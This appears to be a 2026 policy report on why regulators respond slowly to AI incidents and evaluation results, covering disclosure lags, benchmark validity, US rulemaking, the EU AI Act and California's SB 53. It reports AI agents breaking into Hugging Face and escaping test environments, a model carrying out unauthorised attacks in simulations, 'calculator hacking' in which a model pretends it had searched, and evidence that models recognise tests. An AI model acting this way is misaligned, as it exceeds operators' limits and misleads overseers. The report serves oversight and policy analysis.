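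The task force presented disclosure as a national security obligation, but Aydogan notes that its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. The government had in effect announced the duty before building a reporting procedure, and even a company that wanted to comply would have needed to know which events counted and whom to call.

At its first formal meeting the following week, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a way for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The task force has a 120-day deadline, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If the 120 days started that week, they will end in mid-February 2027.

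The day after the meeting, NIST published voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks. Hoefer explains that they define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and so compromises its operator's limits. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker mainly directed it, for example by tricking the model with hidden instructions. The practices also define near misses and set up channels for sharing control incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

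This definition fits the year's events better than any of the binding laws. The Hugging Face incident would easily qualify, and the visa forms probably would too. The invented near miss at the water company would itself count as an incident. The murder tip is less certain, because Anthropic's instructions forbade logging in or entering personal data but not submitting forms.

The practices also include preserving evidence, keeping logs that nobody can alter undetected, and finding the root cause before restarting a system. If companies follow them, an official who receives a report should have much less to reconstruct. But the practices are voluntary and cover training and evaluation. The demand of 9 October is broader and sounds compulsory, but has no stated penalty. Neither would have much shortened the 72 days Anthropic took to notice the Philadelphia tip.

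### Where the time went

Anthropic's slow stage was detection. Where the dates are known to the day, it went public or told those affected within about ten days of finding a problem. OpenAI's weak point before the Hugging Face incident was escalation. A team had seen early signs, but these did not reach the people who could have acted on them. The delays in the RubyGems and wiki incidents can't be divided as clearly into detection and later stages, because OpenAI has not said exactly when it first learned of them.

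Authorities took from one day to almost four months to respond formally, and they moved fastest when they asked the least of the companies. In the steps traced here, no authority ordered a developer to change a model or a test. The companies made changes on their own initiative, mostly before any formal request.

Outsiders were the first to disclose four of the eight incidents or groups of incidents in the table, including all three of OpenAI's. The count leaves out six cases that OpenAI published itself in September, which would make OpenAI look better relative to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports a similar case at Google, whose Gemini got into three real companies' websites during a test in May. Google disclosed it only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached the company. Any such count also misses incidents that nobody has disclosed.

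In the table, the decision lag ends with an authority's first formal step, which is a looser standard than the recalls and rulings used for the earlier cases. For the Hugging Face case and Anthropic's July cases, the lag starts with the company's public announcement. The table gives a range where only the month of an event is known. It has no column for implementation lag because no authority had ordered a change.

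| Incident | Authority | Detection lag | Disclosure lag | Decision lag | First to disclose publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | EU AI Office | 8 days | Unknown; OpenAI sent a notice | Up to 80 days, to information requests | Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face | 15 state attorneys general | 8 days | 2 days | Up to 14 days, to a letter on preserving evidence | Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face | Alabama attorney general | 8 days | 2 days | 34 days, to a subpoena | Hugging Face |
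| Hugging Face | California attorney general | 8 days | 2 days | Up to 118 days, to a lawsuit | Hugging Face |
| RubyGems | EU AI Office | Unknown | Unknown (103–133 days together with detection) | No formal step reported by 18 September | Outside researchers |
| German wiki | EU AI Office | Unknown | No report; leadership reportedly knew for weeks | General warning to developers in early September | Outside researchers |
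| Anthropic's three July cases | EU AI Office | 85–114 days for the earliest | 6 days, to publication | Up to 71 days, to information requests | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's January case | None identified | 6–8 months | 9–39 days, to publication | Unknown | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5 test | UK AI Security Institute | Unknown | None; the institute ran the test | None; it cannot give orders | The institute |
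| Visa forms | State Department and White House | Unknown | Unknown (130–160 days together with detection for the first form) | 1 day, to the demand for disclosure | Anthropic |
| False murder tip | Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 or 10 days | No formal step reported | Anthropic |

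## Why is an evaluation result often not enough to justify a decision?

An evaluation, a structured test of an AI model, shows that the model did something under conditions the tester chose. Officials still have to work out whether the same thing could happen outside a laboratory and what the result means for the public. Nobody had to ask the first question about the 2026 incidents, because they took place on real systems.

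### What a hacked test network shows

The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to measure how well models can hack. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

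The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, so its true success rate under the test conditions is very likely above 78%. But those conditions favoured it. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

To estimate the danger to a real company, an official would need to know how many people try to attack it, how often the safeguards stop them, and how often defenders catch those who get through. An attack that always works in the test would succeed 0.5% of the time if the safeguards stopped 99 attempts in 100 and defenders stopped half of the rest. It would succeed 45% of the time if the safeguards stopped only half of the attempts and defenders stopped one in ten of the rest. These figures are invented, but the test result is compatible with both.

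The result was still good enough for some purposes. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). That advice imposes little burden and makes sense even if such attacks are only possible, especially since a thief who copied the model could remove its safeguards. But an order to withdraw the public version would need evidence about that version.

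### Tests that measure something else

A test can also fail to measure what its name suggests. Construct validity is the degree to which a test's score is evidence about what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

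If two tests measure the same thing, a model that does well on one should do well on the other. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Safety tests with the same stated subject often agreed only weakly. For example, a model's accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, tracked its scores on reasoning tests more closely than its scores on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model, so an official could easily mistake strong reasoning for a lack of bias.

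Tests for bias can agree only weakly with one another and still be good, because "bias" covers several different faults and each test may measure one of them well. An official would have to find out which fault a score measures before relying on it.

A test's format can affect the result as much as its subject does. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of the emergencies they described to it. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that the test resembled an exam, because the assistant had to choose a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message and ask no clarifying questions. These restrictions wouldn't apply if a worried parent consulted it at home. The objection is a good reason to distrust the exact figure, but it doesn't show that the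 assistant is safe.

### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests to predict reliably how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It attributes the gap to three problems, which are that many benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to, good scores don't guarantee good behaviour in use, and no tester can foresee every way a system might fail. In one study it cites, training language models to sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but hardly changed their benchmark scores.

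*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* appears on the website of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, but gives its authors' own views. It attributes the gap to inflated scores and to test conditions that differ from the real world. The five steps are to balance common standards with local needs, test systems throughout their life, build a profession of qualified examiners, fit each test to the company's role, and design the process with broad input while using work already under way. Testing throughout a system's life would probably help most, because it produces evidence from actual use. The roadmap leaves open whether testing should be compulsory.

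OpenAI has measured part of the gap between how a model behaves in an evaluation and how it behaves after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off before a reply, and had an unreleased model write the reply. They counted the bad replies and compared the count with the model's behavior after release.

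They also checked a more traditional test built from prompts that had caused trouble before. When the frequency of a bad behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the traditional test predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, close to chance, while the simulation predicted it 92% of the time. One possible reason is that models can recognise traditional tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of the real conversations. A model could therefore behave differently when tested, but this result doesn't show that one did.

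The simulation has weaknesses too. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each bad behaviour would stay as common as in the previous model. It also underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. In ten million conversations, that would mean 3,520 cases instead of the forecast 170.

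### Fifty reports and two levels of use

Those last figures are rates, which most incident reports lack. In an invented example, an authority receives 50 reports in a year of each of two email agents sending customers' details to the wrong person. Shops used one agent to send a million emails and the other to send a billion. Human staff in this example make the same mistake ten times per million emails.

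| | Little-used agent | Widely used agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in a year | 50 | 50 |
| Emails sent | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Reports per million emails | 50 | 0.05 |
| Compared with human staff | 5 times worse | 200 times better |
| Expected reports if use reached 2 billion emails | 100,000 | 100 |

An authority that saw only the reports might treat the two agents alike. If staff took over the emails, banning the little-used agent would cut the number of mistakes from 50 to about ten, but banning the widely used one would raise it from 50 to about 10,000. Chance can't explain the thousandfold difference between the agents' mistake rates, because with 50 reports the underlying figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 66.

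Both agents exposed 50 customers, so the maker of the widely used one should still fix the fault, even though its rate is low. The rate mainly helps an authority compare the agent with the alternative and predict what will happen as use grows.

The table also assumes that every mistake is reported. In the furniture shop's case, one customer's complaint revealed 212 misdirected emails. If only one mistake in 212 was reported, the widely used agent would make about 10.6 mistakes per million emails and would be no better than the staff. So besides the number of uses, the authority needs an estimate of how many mistakes go unreported.

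An evaluation also has to measure the right set of conversations. A chatbot that encourages self-harm might do so in very few of its conversations overall but in many of those where the user mentions suicide. A company could truthfully quote the low overall rate to reassure a regulator who needs the rate for conversations that mention suicide.

Rare disasters are the hardest to measure. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance is about 10%. If a million simulated conversations contain no failures, the true rate could be as high as three per million.

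Developers hold the best data on how people use their systems. Outsiders can get a rough picture of use from public collections of chats, such as WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues based their forecasts on WildChat, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used the company's own recent data. Forecasts from WildChat are accurate enough to tell the two email agents apart, but the researchers had tested them only on chat. To turn a rate into a number of people harmed, a regulator would still have to ask the company how many conversations there were.

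### Whether anyone else can repeat the test

A decision that rests on one test is weak if nobody else can reproduce the result. Manheim explains in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that results can change with the exact version of the model, the wording of the prompt and the settings, and can vary even when all of these stay the same. A newer model's training data may also have included the questions and answers. Many companies and academics publish too little for others to check what they did. Only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest can't easily tell a real difference between two models from noise.

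In September 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings can be true, because the institute simulated only one kind of situation, a cybersecurity test, and turned off the filters meant to block such attacks. Without access to both sets of tests, an official can't tell which result better reflects how the model behaves in ordinary use.

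To repeat the Zero Energy test, an outside researcher would need a copy of the network and a version of the model without safeguards, which OpenAI would have to supply. Keeping some tests secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. A government could deal with both problems by asking a second institute to repeat the most important tests in confidence.

### Studies of replaced models

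Academic studies are often easier to repeat, but they take longer to appear. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes an Oxford University study in which GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ often gave participants wrong health advice. By the time the article appeared, OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. A study led by a Brown University researcher found that therapy with AI may breach ethical standards. It used models including GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku.

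Research, writing and peer review take time, and reviews of the research take longer. The *International AI Safety Report* came out in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025. It couldn't include the AI Security Institute's April finding that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two models had solved the much harder Zero Energy.

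A company can answer almost any critical study by saying that it has since replaced the model. That is sometimes a fair answer, but it is less convincing for the Oxford study, because most of the wrong advice resulted from how people asked their questions, and that doesn't change with each release. If the researchers have published their materials, outsiders can also check the company's answer fairly quickly by rerunning the test on the new model. Desai and colleagues, for example, released all their models' answers and scores.

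Government institutes can be faster. The AI Security Institute published the Zero Energy result while GPT-6.2 Astra was still one of the most capable models on the market. But when a result is published this quickly, other experts have had less time to find mistakes in it.

### What funding and publicity reward

The funder's interests influence which questions an evaluation answers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) drew on interviews with 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society. It concluded that evaluations seemed to serve companies' needs or academic curiosity more than the interests of regulators or the public. Interviewees also said that results did not always change what a company released.

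In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that journalists and social media reward findings that a new model can do something frightening. Developers may welcome these findings too, because a dangerous ability is also impressive. People are much less interested in how often the model would do it, because the headline is "almost as good with 1% as with 50%". If Leicht is right, too few evaluations report this frequency, which regulators need, as the example of the two email agents shows.

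Leicht gives no data for this claim, and government-funded work is a partial exception to it. The AI Security Institute consulted the National Cyber Security Centre when designing its hardest networks, and its September study measured how often a model misbehaved as well as whether it could. But the institute's Zero Energy result is the kind of finding Leicht expects to attract attention.

Leicht also warns that many testing organisations share funders with groups that campaign for compulsory testing. This gives opponents an easy reason to dismiss the results, even if they are correct. People already interpret the same evidence in opposite ways. Those who worry about a dangerous ability see that the model has it, while sceptics see that the testers asked the model to use it. Leicht argues that publishing alarming results that lead to no action makes this worse, because everyone gets used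 to ignoring them.

### Acting early or waiting

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to those risks.

During the debate over SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill, seventeen researchers argued that "highly committal policy" should rest on evidence that meets "a high evidentiary standard" (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*). They argued that major legislation could do more harm than good if lawmakers don't clearly understand the risk, and that scientific understanding was still quite limited. They also wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology such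 as search engines.

Regulating early can produce bad rules. Researchers noted that no solid evidence supported the computing thresholds in AI laws. Since then, developers have found ways to improve models by using more computing power when the models answer questions, which a threshold based on training doesn't count.

The claim that understanding is limited also remains largely accurate, though more so for how often harm occurs than for what models can do. After Zero Energy, it is hard to argue that AI hacking is speculative. Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a chatbot that gives out information people could find elsewhere. It is less helpful when an agent breaks out of its test environment, because search engines do nothing comparable that could serve as a baseline.

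Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that setting too high a standard of evidence for regulation can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Uncertainty can justify postponing the ban, but it is a reason to introduce the label sooner, because the label produces information. They list 15 process measures for AI, including model registration, independent risk assessments and incident reporting. By their count, as of February 2025, the EU had at least partly adopted 14 of these and the UK one.

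They reply that the existing evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose. This claim is well supported. For example, company filings mention almost none of the known AI incidents. They also suspect that researchers' values and industry funding tilt the evidence towards the benefits of AI. This is less certain, because the publicity that Leicht describes pushes in the opposite direction.

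Critics point out that tobacco and oil companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. This is true, and it is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting. The critics add that five of the 17 researchers had ties to for-profit companies that the original article did not disclose. A later note on the article acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations. But an argument isn't wrong because a tobacco company once used it or because some of its supporters have a financial interest.

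Casper and colleagues also say process rules cost little, and that the harm from occasionally making the wrong company do paperwork is "practically negligible". That seems right for registration, but independent risk assessments cost more, and officials need time to read what companies send them. Still, large developers have already promised to do much of this work voluntarily.

The case for waiting depends most on whether the evidence will arrive without new rules. Some of it will, because outsiders can test any model on sale. Evidence about the number of uses, the rate of failures and the incidents that nobody outside the company noticed is much less likely to arrive, because the developer holds that information and has reasons to withhold it. Casper and colleagues have the better argument on this point. A government that postpones reporting duties until it has better evidence may wait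 indefinitely.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The 17 researchers also called for more transparency, reporting of harmful events and an early warning system "as soon as possible", although they said little about what governments should make compulsory. Five of them later worked on the California report on frontier AI, in which Bommasani and colleagues count modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence, alongside harm that has already occurred. By that definition, an evaluation like Zero Energy can justify immediately demanding a developer's data on safeguards and misuse. The harder disagreement is over whether to restrict a model before those data arrive. That decision also depends on the legal standard of proof and on how easily a government could reverse a mistake.

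## Why do agencies act slowly once they know?

An official who accepts a finding still has to choose which legal power to use, follow its procedure and find people to do the work. In the Autopilot case, NHTSA's decision took 851 days even though it already had a law against defective cars. An agency that wants to bind a whole industry has to write a rule, which usually takes longer.

### The steps of a US federal rule

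Work on a rule begins long before the public hears of it. Officials gather facts, compare options and ask their managers for permission to start. Economists, lawyers and technical experts then draft the rule and an analysis of its costs. If the rule is significant, for example because it would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, the draft goes to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). The agency then publishes the proposal and invites comments. It must address those comments in the final version, which also goes to OIRA if the rule is significant. After publication, opponents can challenge the rule in court.

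The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 16 rules for a 2009 report and found that they took an average of just over four years to complete. Rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission took just over one year, those from the Department of Transportation just over three, and those from the Food and Drug Administration seven. A Department of Transportation rule on event data recorders, which store what a car was doing just before a crash, took 20 months to reach a proposal and another 26 to become final.

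The table breaks GAO's average into its parts. The White House figure comes from *A note on rule reviews at OMB* by CEI, a think tank that campaigns for deregulation. The publication delay comes from The Regulatory Review's *Predicting Regulatory Delay*, which covers 491 major rules from 2004 to 2014.

| Step | Typical time | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Research, drafting and first White House review | 2.6 years | Accuracy, and consistency with other agencies' policies |
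| Public comment, redrafting and second White House review | 1.6 years | Fairness to those affected, and legitimacy |
| Each White House review (included above) | About 2.5 months | A check on costs by someone outside the agency |
| Publication after the final review (included above) | 17 days | An official public text |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | 30 days, or 60 for a major rule | Time to comply, and for Congress to object |
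| Court challenge | Varies; about 20 months in the case below | Legality |

These safeguards catch mistakes. OIRA reviewed 12 of the 16 rules GAO examined, and its reviews changed ten, including the binding text of five. One of those changes to binding text required dietary supplement makers to keep reserve samples for two years instead of three. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that courts and others credit public comment with better rules, fair treatment of people and agency accountability.

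An agency that expects a lawsuit has good reason to spend months documenting options it has already rejected. In October 1981, NHTSA repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Insurers sued, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had failed to explain why it had not simply required airbags. The case concerned a repeal, but courts apply the same test to new rules.

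More than 60% of the average rulemaking time passed before the public saw a proposal, so shortening the comment period could save only part of the remainder. The share taken by White House review also looks modest. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) puts formal review at about 6% of the total for the most economically important rules. Two reviews of the current typical length would take about five months, a larger share but still far less than the drafting.

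Nobody knows how much of the remaining delay comes from technical difficulty, legal procedure or politics. Legal Planet found no hard evidence on their relative weight, partly because much of the work happens out of public view. GAO found that a rule's complexity didn't explain most of the variation in how long rules took, and that some minor rules took as long as major ones. Management priorities also affected timing, because staff set rules aside when something more urgent came up.

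GAO's 16 cases are old and too few to be representative. A later study by the advocacy group Public Citizen, described by Legal Planet, found that economically significant rules took about 2.5 years on average, counting from when a rule first appeared on the government's published agenda, which leaves out some early work. At one release every five months, even 2.5 years would span six generations of models.

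Agencies can issue a rule first and take comments later if they have "good cause", such as an emergency. Of 1,177 major rules published between January 2013 and January 2025, GAO identified 128 that agencies issued without a prior proposal, many of them during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Permission to ask ten companies the same question

An agency may need approval even to find out how common a problem is. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 generally applies when a federal agency asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. The agency has to publish its questions for 60 days of comment, revise them and submit them to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which has up to 60 days to decide. The two periods can total 120 days, not counting the time spent writing the questions and reviewing the comments.

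The act protects businesses, especially small ones, from officials who ask for data they don't need or that another agency already holds. It also forces an agency to work out what it wants to know. But the procedure is better suited to running an annual survey than to investigating a fault that is spreading. Officials who wanted to ask every company using the same email agent as the furniture shop about misdirected emails might have to wait four months before sending the first question.

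The act exempts investigations of specific companies, and an agency in a hurry can also avoid the delay by questioning only nine companies. The Federal Trade Commission sent its questions about companion chatbots to seven, so the ten-company limit did not apply. Even if it had, the 120 days would have accounted for little more than a third of the 324 days that passed after the first lawsuit. Questioning nine companies works well when a handful of developers hold most of the evidence, but badly when the evidence is spread across thousands of deployers.

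### Europe: the law, then the standards, then the power to enforce

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, says lawmakers then "scrambled to modify" it to cover generative models. The final act dates from June 2024, a little over three years after the proposal. During that time, 27 governments and an elected parliament had a say in rules that bind all 27 countries, which makes it harder for any one country to dismiss the act as someone else's law.

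The EU's AI Act states general requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, and leaves the details to technical standards. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers. In 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish the standards by the end of April 2025. They were still unfinished when the EU postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in July 2026.

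Standards committees work by consensus, and many of their experts come from the companies that will have to comply. This makes the standards more workable but slower to write, since the experts best placed to finish them may have little reason to hurry. If the regulator had enforced the act without the standards, companies would not have known how accurate their systems had to be, and courts might have been reluctant to uphold fines based on the regulator's own judgment.

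Developers of general-purpose models took on their duties on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026. The gap gave companies time to change their practices and the AI Office time to recruit and write procedures. It also meant that the office could only request cooperation when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

The duties for general-purpose models became enforceable more than five years after the proposal, and those for most high-risk systems will take over six and a half. These figures aren't comparable with the American averages, which cover only cases where Congress had already passed a law giving the agency its power.

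Much of the European delay should also happen only once. The Commission announced its first information requests in October 2026, within ten weeks of gaining its powers, and it will not have to repeat the previous five years for the next finding. The exception is a problem that lawmakers did not foresee. For example, if a court ruled that the act does not cover models in testing, the EU would have to amend it again.

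### Too few people to read the reports

Agencies also need staff who can understand a technical finding. In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants as well as technology specialists. The UK's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff at around the same time. The AI Office, which has powers across the whole EU, may well have had fewer technical staff than the UK institute, which cannot order companies to do anything.

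Agencies struggle to hire partly because AI companies want the same people. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice, lists 18 writers and advisers. One has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and two have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI. The group is too small to show anything about the wider job market, but these are the sort of people such an office would want to hire.

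Agencies find it hard to show how much faster they would be with more staff. None of the four agencies that GAO examined in 2009 routinely tracked how much staff time each rule took. An official at the Department of Transportation said such data could help determine how many more staff days it would take to speed up rulemaking.

A small office can fall behind quickly. Suppose two reviewers can each check two incident reports a month. If three reports arrive each month, the reviewers keep up. If lawmakers widen the definition of an incident and six arrive each month, the backlog grows by two a month. After a year it holds 24 reports, and a new one waits six months for review. A third reviewer would stop the backlog growing but wouldn't clear it.

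The office could also triage reports, reading the most urgent first. If one report in six is urgent, the two reviewers could start on each urgent one within about two weeks, when one of them finishes their current report. This would reduce the delay for dangerous findings without new staff, but the other reports would wait longer. It works only if someone can recognise an urgent case from the first report, which in California may contain only a short, plain statement of what happened.

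Ziosi and colleagues list triage among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also want the state to get better at evaluating models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. These aims conflict in the short run, because staff will have more to read. The state would be wise to settle its triage rules before it widens the definition of a serious incident.

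### Reports to an office that cannot act on them

Under SB 53, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, but the attorney general handles penalties. In September 2026 the state assigned a third body, the Government Operations Agency, to set criteria for independent organisations that will check AI models for safety risks.

An official at the emergency office can't order a developer to change anything, but can pass an alarming report to the attorney general. The attorney general's lawyers then have to understand it, decide whether anyone broke the law and possibly ask a court for help. Fewer staff can read companies' summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, because the law limits access to those with "a specific need to know", according to the text in Counsel Stack, a legal database. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but it makes it less likely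 that somebody will connect a line in one company's summary with an incident at another.

There are decent arguments for this arrangement, but none requires a slow handover, and the law could have set a deadline for the emergency office to pass on a serious report. An emergency office is used to taking urgent calls and working with the police. Companies may also describe their mistakes more frankly to an office that can't fine them, as they seem to do with Britain's testing institute. And a prosecutor is less likely to act on a misunderstanding if another office has to persuade them first.

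A related weakness is that developers have to follow their own published safety frameworks, but the state has no systematic way to check that they do. ARI, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, pointed this out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) and expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues are more positive and say the law lets government bodies verify companies' claims. Both can be right, since the state may check a claim but nobody has to check them all. The independent checkers could close some of this gap, but under the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 May 2027 just to publish the criteria they must meet.

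### No duty to answer

ARI's prediction came true in one respect in September 2026, when a prominent complaint under SB 53 came from outside government. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of at least three violations of the law. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the complaint. In May, OpenAI had published the framework that the law requires, in which it promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

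OpenAI said it was confident that it complied and pointed to evaluations it had published under a separate framework. The watchdog replied that that framework doesn't assess loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, and the attorney general could find out by asking. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, so three violations would cost at most $3 million.

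Whoever is right, the law does not require any official to answer the Midas Project. By contrast, a federal agency that proposes a rule must address the significant comments it receives, and NHTSA is supposed to grant or deny a petition for a defect investigation within 120 days. Neither duty forces the agency to agree, but a written refusal gives outsiders something to correct or challenge. If the agency stays silent, they can't tell whether it rejected a finding or never read it.

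Officials reasonably fear a duty to reply to every complaint, because campaigners could overwhelm an office with them, and AI makes it easy to write thousands of plausible ones. A duty limited to findings from recognised testers, or to those that come with reproducible evidence, would be easier to manage.

### The veto of SB 1047 and the return of the kill switch

Sometimes an agency is slow because politicians have decided not to give it a power. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. CSIS describes this provision, often called a kill switch, as one of the most controversial parts of the bill. Pho recalls that eight of the state's members of Congress had taken the unusual step of intervening in the state debate.

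In his veto message, Newsom argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That was a fair criticism, but it applies almost equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later and which also covers only models above a very high computing threshold. A better argument for waiting was that in 2024, agents that escaped from their tests and broke into other companies were largely hypothetical. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, published by the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, praises SB 53 for basing its rules on demonstrated risks and leaving room for experiment.

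The demonstration came in July 2026. On 18 November, 780 days after the veto, Newsom published recommendations that would require developers to have verified ways of shutting down their models and would let the state order an emergency shutdown. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments. An earlier law might not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, since OpenAI could hardly have shut down an attack it had not noticed, but the state would by now have some experience with which shutdown methods work.

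A requirement to hire outside evaluators was also dropped and later proposed again. California legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS. New York dropped a similar requirement from its RAISE Act after fierce opposition, while Illinois kept one. By November 2026, California's advisers were recommending compulsory independent testing.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53. The sequence of amendments fits that account, but it can't show how much the lobbying mattered compared with legislators' own doubts. Companies know things that legislators don't, such as whether a proposed test is feasible, and in 2025 California had no standards for judging whether an evaluator was competent or independent. Independence is a real problem, and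 Rif Saurous of METR, which evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Lawmakers could have addressed this problem by writing standards for evaluators in 2025 instead of dropping the duty.

The November recommendations, which would also cut the 15-day reporting limit to 48 hours, still have no legal force, and legislators can't introduce bills until they return on 7 December 2026. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, more than 17 months after OpenAI announced its role in the break-in. A bill with a two-thirds majority in both houses can take effect immediately. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to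 move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

### Washington against the states

While California debated how strictly to regulate AI, the federal government tried to limit state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on them and dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict some federal funding for states whose laws he considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would regulate AI lightly and override many state laws.

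The administration argues that 50 different sets of rules would burden American companies in a race with China. This is partly persuasive, because a developer trains one model for the whole country and smaller companies would struggle most to follow conflicting rules. But the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois define an incident in nearly the same way, so state rules on incidents differ less than the argument suggests. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described SB 53 as filling a void left by Congress, and overriding the state laws without replacing them would reopen that void.

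The threats' effect on delay is hard to measure. They did not stop New York and Illinois, which completed their laws after the executive order or at about the same time. The threats may have encouraged legislators to choose narrower wording, but the companies were also lobbying for that.

Elections also interrupt federal work. GAO found that after every change of party in the White House since 1981, the new administration had recommended delaying rules issued at the end of the old one. Voters can reasonably expect a new president to review a predecessor's last-minute rules, but an agency that has spent four years on a rule may have to defend it again.

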